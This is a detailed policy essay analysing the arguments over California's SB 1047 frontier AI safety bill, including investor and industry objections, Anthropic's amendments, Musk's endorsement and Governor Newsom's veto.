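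Ramaswamy also argued that the Constitution generally bars states from regulating conduct outside their borders, and that nothing in the bill limited it to developers with a connection to California. Wiener had said it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy was right about the wording, since even the California Legislature's final text defines a "developer" without mentioning California, though a court might have read Wiener's limit into the law. Ramaswamy expected courts to confine it to work done in California, which would let developers avoid it by moving. But a law that was easy to avoid would burden interstate trade less, so his prediction weakens his Commerce Clause argument.

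### Is it enough to punish misuse?

The other investors and their allies made much the same argument about misuse. More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter, by The Markup's count. They wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). In a letter on 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, asked legislators to focus on "specific high-risk applications" (NVCA, 2024).

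After the mid-August amendments, eight groups asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in a letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. The other signatories included the Chamber of Progress, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. The groups accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but wrote that its fundamental problem remained: "it regulates model development instead of misuse".

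a16z partner Anjney Midha took the most extreme position. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, called for "zero liability at the model layer". That would give developers more protection than they already had under ordinary negligence law.

The argument for regulating only misuse has four premises:

1. The person who uses a model to cause harm is responsible for that harm.
2. Developers cannot control what users do.
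3. Punishing harmful users gives the public enough protection.
4. The catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent are theoretical.

Someone who uses a model to build a weapon is more to blame than the company that trained the model, but both can be responsible for the harm. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* says that AI developers "bear some responsibility" even for consequences they did not intend. SB 1047 limited this responsibility to harms that a model had caused or "materially enabled", so a developer whose model made no real difference would not have been liable.

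SB 1047 also covered catastrophic damage done by a model acting largely on its own. Midha thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue in this way, but if they did, a law that punished only malicious users would not help.

The eight groups quoted a letter from California members of Congress, who considered it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control" what people do with their products. That would be unreasonable, but SB 1047 required reasonable care, not complete control. Developers can decide how well to test a model, how to protect it from theft and whether to release it.

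The premise is strongest for open-weight models. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Deciding whether to publish a model is therefore the developer's last real chance to prevent misuse.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *FLOOR ALERT*, sent to legislators after the August amendments, gave a harder example. A developer might deliberately leave weapons data out of a model's training, and someone else might then add it by fine-tuning. The Chamber claimed the developer would be liable for any resulting harm. Under the amended text, however, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties and that the original model had materially enabled the harm. Calvin explained that a developer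 would not be responsible if the culprit could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch. It would still have been hard to predict how a court would treat a general-purpose model that made the weapons data much more useful.

Ramaswamy pointed out that federal law already bans biological weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and large-scale cyberattacks, so he thought another law aimed at AI would add little. But these criminal laws work best against people who expect to be caught and care about the punishment, and are much less likely to deter a terrorist who is willing to die or hackers protected by a foreign government. Most culprits also could not pay for $500 million of damage.

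The United States guards against biological weapons both by punishing offenders and by restricting who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, although nearly everyone who works with them is honest. The investors could fairly reply that such controls burden many people to stop a few. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is, so the third premise depends heavily on the fourth.

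The eight groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" and noted that nobody had used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. This point is weaker than it sounds because SB 1047 was meant for models more powerful than any that existed in 2024, so nobody could have misused them yet.

The groups also cited research that found large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and concluded that they pose no existential threat. That finding might be reassuring about a model turning against people by itself, but it has little bearing on misuse, because a person who wants to build a weapon can ask the model for help.

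Evidence from 2025 made the claim much harder to defend, though it still consisted of warnings about what might happen. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic".

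In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to do most of the work in a cyber-espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign was far less serious than the mass casualties or $500 million of damage that SB 1047 defined as critical harm, but it was real misuse of a frontier model by people American prosecutors would struggle to reach.

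The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those of 2024, so the lack of earlier catastrophes is now weaker evidence that the risk is small. The fourth premise is no longer a good reason to do nothing about developers, though it could still support an argument that the burdens of SB 1047's particular duties outweighed their benefits.

### Could developers have gone to jail?

The investors' most alarming claim, made in Y Combinator's letter, was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim referred to the annual certificate of compliance, which the July text required developers to sign under penalty of perjury.

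The claim was false. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest but mistaken prediction would not count. Brookings reached the same conclusion and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent to lie is hard to prove. The National Venture Capital Association's warning of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities" was closer to the truth, though only deliberate misrepresentation would be perjury.

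In his August letter, Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but argued that company officers could still face criminal liability for omitting a dire but unlikely outcome from the certificate. This argument was not much stronger than Y Combinator's version, because an officer who had honestly judged the outcome too remote to mention would not have been lying.

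More practically, he argued that lawyers would probably have told companies to list every conceivable risk, so the state would have learned very little from the certificates. Brookings also mentioned a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

The August amendments removed the perjury clause but left in place California's existing civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are rare.

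### Would the bill have covered start-ups?

Wiener said SB 1047 applied to "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz replied that even young AI companies routinely had training costs above $100 million, and that several companies it funded had raised well over that amount.

Both sides were imprecise about the bill's $100 million threshold, which counted the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, not money raised from investors or spending on staff and data. Very few start-ups could spend that much on computing power for one model, but the bill would have covered any that did, because it had no exemption for young companies. a16z had invested in some of the start-ups most likely to reach the threshold.

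The venture capital association's figures suggest that such companies were unusual. It reported that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, or about $38 million each on average. A start-up that spent that entire amount on training one model would still have been far below the threshold.

Ramaswamy also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Brookings found he had misread the definition of a developer. The bill applied to modified copies, but the duties fell on whoever had trained the original model, unless the person modifying it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

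He made another mistake in predicting that the bill would soon cover many more models. He counted at least three existing models whose training had exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The figures for all three models were for original training, where the threshold was 10^26 operations.

Midha's version of this argument got the effect of the compute threshold backwards. He said the threshold would cover many more models because better algorithms would soon match the abilities of a 10^26-operation model with far fewer operations. But a model that needed fewer operations would have been less likely to reach the threshold. His point about algorithms is a good reason to think that a compute threshold will eventually miss dangerous models.

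a16z was right about one part of the July text. The fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have changed it. As computing became cheaper, or if the Division lowered the threshold, smaller companies might have been covered. The August amendments fixed this with a $10 million minimum that no agency could change.

The eight groups then raised a new objection to the cost thresholds. They argued that cloud providers negotiate so many private discounts that nobody could work out an "average market price", which would leave developers subject to "regulatory whim". But the bill left this calculation to developers and required only that the developer's assessment be reasonable. The uncertainty would have mattered mainly to companies very close to a threshold.

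Start-ups could also have suffered indirectly if larger companies stopped publishing models that the start-ups relied on. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, said in Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train large models, and that the bill took no account of how differently they work. These objections were more serious than the claim that SB 1047 would directly regulate ordinary start-ups.

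### Did developers have to be able to shut down other people's copies?

The bill was less clear than Wiener claimed about which models the shutdown requirement covered. He said that it applied only to models within the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill in June to make this "crystal clear". But according to the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". Only the part about derivatives mentioned the developer's control.

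Ramaswamy concluded that a developer would have to be able to shut down a covered model even after losing control of it. This was a reasonable reading, but not the only one. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy running on someone else's computer seemed to fall under the item limited to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Brookings considered the drafting ambiguous and did not treat this complaint as a clear misrepresentation. In August Wiener settled the question by adding the same phrase to the second item.

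a16z's other complaints about the shutdown requirement were weaker. Ramaswamy compared a kill switch to a backdoor in encryption, which criminals can use as easily as the authorities. But the committee's staff had explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model. Being able to turn off one's own servers does not put a secret weakness in the model itself. He also said it was impractical to know before training whether a model would be covered, although a company planning to spend $100 million on computing would surely have estimated the number of operations and the price.

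### What the August amendments changed for a16z

Wiener's amendments of 15 August came less than two weeks after a16z's letter. They dealt with several of its complaints, at least in part.

| a16z's objection | Effect of the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Coverage of start-ups | Mostly met: fine-tuning counts only above $10 million, but the bill still has no exemption for start-ups |
| Perjury | Met: the clause is gone |
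| New civil liability | Partly met: civil penalties on developers for safety violations require harm or an imminent risk, but most duties remain and audits begin two years earlier |
| Harm to California's economy from regulating development | Not met: duties still begin before training, and the ban on unreasonable risk now covers most internal use |
| Vagueness | Partly met: "reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard, but "unreasonable risk" is still undefined |
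| Shutdown | Mostly met: the duty covers only models the developer controls, but still begins before training |
| Treatment of open models | Partly met: small fine-tuners have more protection, but open-weight models have no exemption |

a16z did not change its position. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, dismissed the amendments as "window dressing" in a post on X, as SC Media reported. Wiener had complained in July that neither a16z nor Y Combinator had sent him a detailed proposal, or explained how else to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Ramaswamy's letter asked him to reconsider the perjury clause and offered further talks, but it suggested no wording for a version that the firm could support.

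Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation's political arm co-sponsored the bill, had predicted this, telling Bloomberg, in a remark Goldman quotes, that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". That may be a little unfair, because Wiener never offered a16z the change it wanted most, an end to regulating developers before they released anything. But the firm's reaction does suggest that its complaints about perjury, fine-tuning costs and the wording of the shutdown clause were secondary. Fixing them could not win over a firm that opposed pre-release regulation of developers in principle.

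## Why did Anthropic ask for amendments, and why did Elon Musk back the bill?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted California to hold developers responsible for catastrophes rather than supervise how they prevented them. Unlike OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, it told legislators which clauses to change and how. Wiener accepted many of its requests. Anthropic then judged that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but never endorsed it. Elon Musk, who founded the rival developer xAI, backed the bill, arguing that governments should regulate any technology that could endanger the public.

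### Anthropic's proposal of July 2024

Anthropic (2024) explained its position on 23 July in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Its formal position was "support if amended". Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood. It would support the bill if legislators made all the changes Anthropic requested, and might or might not support it if they made only some.

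Like the bill's supporters, Dempsey thought AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. He also thought private companies had too little incentive to prevent it. Anthropic already had a safety plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each generation of models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards when a model crosses a risk threshold. After applying the policy to two product launches, the company considered such a plan a reasonable burden for anyone who could spend $100 million on training a model.

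His main objection was to the state deciding what a good plan should contain. He proposed replacing most of the bill's enforcement provisions with three rules:

1. Anyone developing a model that costs more than $100 million to train must publish a safety and security protocol, but the state does not prescribe its contents.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state can act only if a developer fails to publish or follow its protocol, makes false statements about it, or creates an imminent risk of catastrophe.
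3. If a catastrophe occurs and a defect in the protocol materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if someone else misused the model.

If a developer promises in its protocol to test whether a model can help make a virus more contagious, then skips the test, the state can take it to court immediately. If the developer never promised to run the test, the state can do nothing unless a catastrophe is imminent. But if terrorists later use the model to make such a virus, and other developers routinely ran the test, a court could hold the developer partly liable for the deaths. Dempsey expected the risk of liability to make companies careful in advance, and best practices to emerge as they experimented.

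### Why an AI developer is different from a laptop maker

Dempsey argued that an AI developer should be liable for someone else's crime because it can train its model to avoid destructive behaviour and resist misuse. He wrote that courts rightly do not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. He concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures to prevent them.

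This argument contradicts the investors' claim that developers cannot control what users do. It also carries some weight because Anthropic was offering models to millions of people, so the duty it argued for could one day cost it a great deal of money.

The comparison works less well for open-weight models, because after release their developer has little more control over them than a laptop maker has over its laptops. Anthropic did not publish its models' weights, so accepting this duty was easier for it than for Meta.

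Dempsey saw the bill mostly as a way to strengthen and clarify tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries. Published protocols would show what each company considered reasonable care, so a court could compare them. The comparison would help less if every developer had a weak protocol, because each company could point to the others in its defence, although courts can still decide that a whole industry has been careless.

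### Which requests did Wiener accept?

Wiener said his amendments of 15 August took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares its main requests with the California Legislature's final text.

| Anthropic's request | Text as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division, but the Government Operations Agency issues guidance and binding rules for auditors | Mostly met |
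| Remove the perjury clause | No perjury clause | Met |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Civil penalties on developers for safety violations require harm or an imminent risk, but the Attorney General can seek an injunction over any violation | Partly met |
| Remove the duties on cloud providers | Duties remain | Refused |
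| Extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days | 72 hours | Refused |
| Protect only direct employees who report false statements about a protocol or failures to follow it | Protection still covers reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm, and contractors who work on those risks | Mostly refused |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Mostly met |

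Wiener also dropped the rules on uniform prices, as Anthropic had asked, and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. The July text required developers to assess a model before using it, which could have prevented outside experts from testing it first, a problem Dempsey called a "catch-22". The final text fixed this by exempting use for reasonable evaluation.

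Dempsey had also wanted to delete the catch-all category of other grave harms, which he considered vague, and to exclude authorised American military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm. The final text kept the catch-all and replaced the proposed military exclusion with a narrower clause, under which requirements did not apply if they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

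The whistleblower provisions changed only slightly. Anthropic had complained that the July wording could cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. Calvin said contractors would no longer have to run their own reporting systems, because their staff could use the developer's. This removed some of the burden without narrowing what people could report.

The final fine-tuning rule was sometimes more generous than the one Anthropic requested. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the final threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations equals $30 million. Anthropic's threshold would have been $15 million for a model that cost $150 million to train. For a model that cost $1 billion, it would have been $100 million, so the final rule was stricter.

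The table simplifies the changes to pre-harm enforcement. The July text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), allowed civil penalties for any violation from 2026, but allowed injunctions only if a model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August amendments moved that condition from injunctions to civil penalties. Developers no longer had to fear a large fine for a paperwork failure, but the bill now left the limits on injunctions to California's general law.

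As a result, the final bill was weaker in one way than Anthropic's proposal. Dempsey wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that published no protocol or ignored the one it had. Under the final text, that developer would probably have faced no civil penalty or injunction unless the failure caused harm or an imminent risk.

ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that some industry experts were upset with Wiener for weakening the bill at technology companies' request.

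### What did Anthropic tell Newsom in August?

Anthropic told the Los Angeles Times on 15 August that it would review the amendments when the new wording was available. Six days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He put the new text about halfway between Anthropic's version and the original.

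Amodei thought the clearest benefit was that every developer would need a safety plan and would have to be honest about it. Some companies still had no plan, and others had been vague about theirs. Nothing specifically stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. He also welcomed tying a developer's liability to the quality of its plan, because this would encourage companies to invest in research on reducing risks, not just in making their models more powerful. Complying seemed feasible for companies like Anthropic, and he was much less worried than before that the bill would hinder innovation.

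Amodei's most detailed concern was about audits. The Government Operations Agency would have issued non-binding guidance on developers' safety plans and binding rules for auditors, who would have had to check compliance with the bill's whole safety section, including the duty of reasonable care. An auditor might therefore have treated the guidance as the definition of reasonable care and criticised any developer that departed from it. Developers would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations, and Amodei did not expect unnecessary enforcement, but he worried that the wording was ambiguous.

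He also thought the Attorney General could misuse the power to seek injunctions before any harm had happened. And he repeated Anthropic's objections to the cloud providers' duties, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. He expected all these burdens to be manageable if state officials applied the law with restraint.

Amodei never asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, though several news reports described this letter as support. Fortune (2024) wrote that Anthropic had "cautiously supported" the bill, and THE Journal (2024) ran the headline "Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation". Amodei presented the letter as help with the governor's decision, and gave advice on regulating AI whether or not the bill became law. The July offer of support did not apply either, because it depended on legislators making every change. The following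 year, by contrast, Anthropic (2025) titled its announcement on Wiener's next bill "Anthropic is endorsing SB 53".

Anthropic's favourable assessment of SB 1047 in its August letter was useful evidence for the bill's supporters, because a company that would have had to obey the bill had examined its duties one by one and concluded that it could probably accept them.

OpenAI's letter opposing the bill was also dated 21 August. Both companies thought that catastrophic misuse was partly a national security matter and that the federal government might in theory be best placed to deal with it. But Amodei doubted that Congress would act in time, since he thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. OpenAI was also concerned about expertise, but Amodei thought the federal AI Safety Institute would probably publish guidance on national security risks that California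 could use in its own rules.

Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition it faced, because they had taken too long to remove unnecessary burdens. Dempsey had similarly predicted in July that a simpler bill would win wider support. The August amendments partly tested this prediction, and did not win over OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic might reply that legislators had made only some of the changes it requested.

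### Is it safe to wait until harm has happened?

Anthropic's July proposal relied mainly on companies' fear of having to pay for a catastrophe. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so this fear stops growing once the damages would exceed the company's assets.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion is considering a safeguard that costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. On average the safeguard saves society $1 billion, far more than it costs. But the most the developer can lose in court is $20 billion, so the same reduction in risk is worth only $20 million to it. If the developer cares only about money, it will not buy the safeguard. Punitive damages do not change this, because a bankrupt company cannot pay those either.

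Some harms also cannot be reversed. Compensation does not bring back people killed in a pandemic, and nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world. Ordinary negligence law can improve as courts and companies learn from each accident, but that is a poor way to learn about accidents that might kill millions of people.

Dempsey said one advantage of his approach was that honest sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". This is an odd advantage, since most of the peril would fall on other people. A developer that wrongly believed its model was harmless would take few precautions, whatever the potential liability.

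Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first attempt to apply it still exposed many ambiguities. The policy was less than a year old and, according to Dempsey, the first of its kind in the industry. He thought there was a substantial risk that state officials would choose ineffective measures, and that strict rules would lock companies into poor practices. Amodei suggested in August that detailed rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. He noted that such rules often work well in mature industries like aerospace and car manufacturing.

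This is a good argument against writing a list of required tests into law, but a weaker one against enforcing a general duty of care before harm occurs. A court can see that a company has run no serious tests without knowing which test is best. Dempsey's proposal would have let the state intervene if the danger was imminent. Officials would have needed some way to find out about the danger, yet Anthropic wanted to abolish the body that would have received developers' safety reports and to protect fewer kinds of whistleblowing.

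Amodei's estimates are also a problem for this answer. If serious misuse was possible within one to three years, and best practices might take two or three years to develop, the first catastrophe could come before the rules. Anthropic took precautions over Claude Opus 4 just nine months after his letter.

Amodei accepted part of the objection, writing that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. He suggested strengthening incentives through liability, private regulators or the regulation of insurance. Compulsory insurance would help with companies that cannot pay for the damage they cause, because an insurer has a reason to inspect safeguards before anything goes wrong. But no insurer could cover every trillion-dollar loss, and SB 1047 did not require developers to buy insurance.

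The final bill kept annual audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, both of which applied before any harm occurred, and Anthropic still judged it favourably. Unlike Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic therefore objected to the amount of pre-harm enforcement, not to all of it.

### Musk's endorsement

Musk announced his support on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly vote. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, but wrote that California "should probably pass" SB 1047. He explained that he had argued for more than 20 years for regulating AI, just as governments regulate other products and technologies that could endanger the public. In another post, quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024), he pointed out that most of xAI's team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too".

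The endorsement was hesitant, and Business Insider reports that Musk called it a "bitter pill". Still, he said the bill should pass, which Amodei had not said in a much longer letter. Musk did not discuss any of the bill's provisions, so his posts give almost no information about which duties he found acceptable or what he would have changed.

Press coverage hinted at other motives. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that Musk had co-founded OpenAI, fallen out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued the company twice. Business Insider noted that Musk was trying to dominate the field despite his warnings about AI, and that xAI had raised $6 billion in May. Readers could easily conclude that rivalry explained the endorsement, though neither report claimed this.

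Rivalry is a possible but not very convincing motive for Musk's support. SB 1047 would have applied to xAI on the same terms as OpenAI, and Hetzner reported that xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis for training models. xAI might even have had more work to do, since Dempsey's examples of companies that already had safety frameworks included OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not xAI. Requiring everyone to write such plans would not be an obvious way to help a company that was trying to catch up.

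Musk also had little reason to do Wiener a personal favour, because the two had clashed over a California law on whether schools tell parents about a child's gender identity. Dan Hendrycks, who had testified for the bill and advised xAI on safety, was a more likely influence. Some of the bill's supporters gave him part of the credit for Musk's decision. This would fit Musk's own explanation, since Hendrycks was also worried about catastrophic risks.

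xAI itself does not appear to have taken a formal position. Some accounts count the company as a supporter, but Musk posted in his own name, and his posts were not a letter to legislators on the company's behalf.

According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed a statement of support published on 9 September, along with around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This was the nearest xAI came to a statement of its own. The signatories signed as individuals, so they did not commit their employers. They challenged Meta's claim that the necessary tests did not exist, writing that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

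## What did Newsom's veto argue, and does the argument hold?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because he thought a model's size and cost were poor measures of its danger. He was right that the bill would have missed a small but dangerous model, but that is a reason to cover more models rather than none. The alternative he hinted at, basing rules on where people use a system, would do little to prevent the catastrophes that worried the bill's supporters. He also rejected some of the industry's main arguments, including OpenAI's claim that states should leave national security risks to the federal government.

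### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) explained the veto in a short message to the state Senate. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The law should respond to the actual risks of an AI system.
2. Cost and computation are poor measures of those risks, because smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so.
3. A law that covers only the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security", while holding back useful innovation.
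4. SB 1047 ignores whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.
5. It therefore applies strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them.
6. So SB 1047 is not the best way to protect the public.

Newsom presented the first step as an open question, but his conclusion depends on it. He also wanted any law to keep pace with the technology and to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", presumably a study of how AI systems' abilities are developing.

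Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered both too little and too much. A poor proxy for risk can cause both problems, though some critics found the combination absurd. If a state inspected brakes only on cars worth over $100,000, it would miss dangerous cheap cars and waste the time of people with safe expensive ones.

### Did Newsom want to regulate only uses?

Many readers took the veto message as a call for use-based rules. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus "only on AI deployed in high-risk environments". Newsom criticised the bill for ignoring uses but did not write that "only", so his criticism is compatible with a law that considers both the model and its use.

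Other parts of the message seem more supportive of an upstream rule. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He did not say who must adopt them, but SB 1047's central requirement was a safety protocol written by the developer, so he probably meant developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) more accurately described him as supporting the bill's safety objectives while rejecting the bill.

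The California Governor's Office's press release from the same day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), supports both readings. It promised guardrails for the "deployment" of generative AI, but also a study of frontier models' capabilities and risks. Newsom would have had less need for that study if he had decided to regulate only uses of AI.

The AI bills he signed that season were also a mixture. The release gives their number as 17 but lists 18, which matches the count in the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Decoding California's Recent AI Laws* (2024). Most concern particular uses. For example, health care providers must tell patients when generative AI has written a clinical message, and political committees must disclose AI-generated images in their advertisements.

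At least two of the new laws put duties on developers. SB 942 requires developers of certain generative AI systems to mark their systems' output and offer tools to detect it. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. In his analysis of the veto on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that AB 2013 also applies to open models, and that developers must disclose who owns their data and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. AB 2013 is an upstream rule with no $100 million threshold, though it has a few exemptions, such as for systems used only to fly aircraft.

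None of the 18 bills required a developer to test a model for catastrophic risks. SB 896 came closest, but it required the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through events that could cause mass casualties.

### Which industry arguments did he accept?

| Argument | Who made it | Newsom's response |
|---|---|---|
| The bill would damage California's AI industry | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly accepted: he warned about lost innovation and noted that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies are in the state |
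| The law should focus on high-risk applications | California Chamber of Commerce, National Venture Capital Association | Partly accepted: the law should consider the setting, but he did not rule out duties on developers |
| The science of AI safety is too immature | Meta, House Science Committee Democrats | Partly accepted: rules need better evidence, but the state should not wait for a catastrophe |
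| The harms are theoretical | NetChoice and seven other groups | Rejected |
| States should leave national security risks to the federal government | OpenAI, House Science Committee Democrats | Rejected |
| The bill would discourage open-weight models | Meta, Mozilla | Not mentioned |
| The shutdown requirement is dangerous or impractical | Andreessen Horowitz | Not mentioned |

Newsom wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He added that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. This contradicted the main argument in OpenAI's letter. It was also in tension with the position of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had asked for a veto partly because the bill would duplicate federal efforts.

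Opponents of the bill welcomed the veto without discussing this part of it. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Representative Lofgren praised the decision and repeated that the issue should be handled at the federal level. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* that it looked forward to working with state lawmakers on areas "such as deepfakes, child safety, and AI literacy". The list did not include frontier safety, although Newsom had just promised to work on it with the legislature.

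The argument about small models seems to have been largely Newsom's own. The companies and investors had mostly complained that SB 1047 would cover too many developers, so it would have been strange for them to ask for it to cover more.

### Three test cases

Newsom's argument is easier to judge by using examples to compare SB 1047 with a hypothetical California rule based on how AI is used. That rule would put duties on anyone using AI in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data, the three factors he named.

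When Newsom wrote about basic functions, he had in mind cases like a frontier model drafting an email to a plumber. A rule based on how a model is used would require nothing here, but SB 1047 would have required the model's developer to write a protocol, run tests and pay for audits, even though the email poses no danger.

But the developer would have had the same duties whether its model drafted one email or a billion, and the person sending the email would have had none. If compliance cost $5 million a year and the model handled 10 billion requests in that time, that would be a twentieth of a cent per request. Mowshowitz points out that the bill restricted the release of dangerous models, not particular functions. A general-purpose model that can draft emails may also be able to help with a weapon, and its developer releases both abilities together.

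Newsom's objection is stronger for a very large model that can do only harmless things, such as forecast the weather. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol and an annual audit for that model too, even if the tests were simple.

SB 1047 would have put no safety duties on the developer of a small biology model that cost $2 million to train, even if the model could help design a more contagious virus. The state agency could not have fixed this, because it could lower the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. Even the whistleblower clause in the California Legislature's final text would have protected an employee who reported the model only if the employer, or a company that the employer worked for as a contractor, also developed a covered model.

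Newsom was therefore right about the gap, but a use-based rule would not fill it well. It might apply to a hospital that used the model on patients' genetic data, or to a drug company's laboratory. Someone who downloaded the model to make a weapon would ignore it. To guard against that person, the law would have to make the developer test the model or restrict access to it, whatever its customers said they wanted it for. That would be another rule on developers, with a threshold based on the model's abilities or training data instead of its size.

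If someone working alone at home had used a frontier model to attack the power grid and caused $600 million of damage, that would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. The bill would have required the developer to assess beforehand whether its model could enable such an attack, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. The Attorney General could have sued if the developer had neglected these duties.

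The use-based rule would have almost no effect here. The attacker is not running a bank or a hospital, or deciding whom to hire. Operating a power grid is a high-risk activity, but the electricity company is not using the model. The state can already prosecute the attacker, and it could require electricity companies to improve their defences. Neither would give the developer a reason to make the model harder to misuse.

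SB 1047 also had limits in this case, because the attack would probably not have counted as a critical harm if it had caused $50 million of damage and no mass casualties.

Newsom's three factors work well for identifying the risk of harms like biased hiring or leaks of medical records, which come from the way an organisation uses AI in its ordinary work. They are much less useful for deliberate catastrophic misuse, because an attacker need not work in any setting the law has marked as risky.

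### Is it better to regulate by use?

Timothy B. Lee made a more careful argument for looking beyond the model in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill*. He compared AI models to computer chips. The same image sensor can go into an ordinary smartphone or a hidden spy camera, so inspecting the sensor doesn't show whether the finished product is harmful. Companies likewise combine a model with other components to make a chatbot, a medical tool or a self-driving car, so Lee thought regulators needed to understand the whole system.

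This is convincing for a self-driving car, whose safety depends on its sensors and brakes as well as its software. It is less convincing for a model that can explain how to make a weapon, because a user needs little more than the model and a way to enter text. Lee also wrote that nobody ships a bare model to consumers, but developers of open-weight models publish something close to a bare model. SB 1047 partly allowed for his point by letting developers take safeguards into account when testing a model.

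The think tank AEI defended the veto in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*. It used a version of the California Chamber of Commerce's car comparison, likening the bill's liability rules to penalising car manufacturers for accidents. Wiener's earlier answer, that the law also makes manufacturers design safer vehicles, applies here too.

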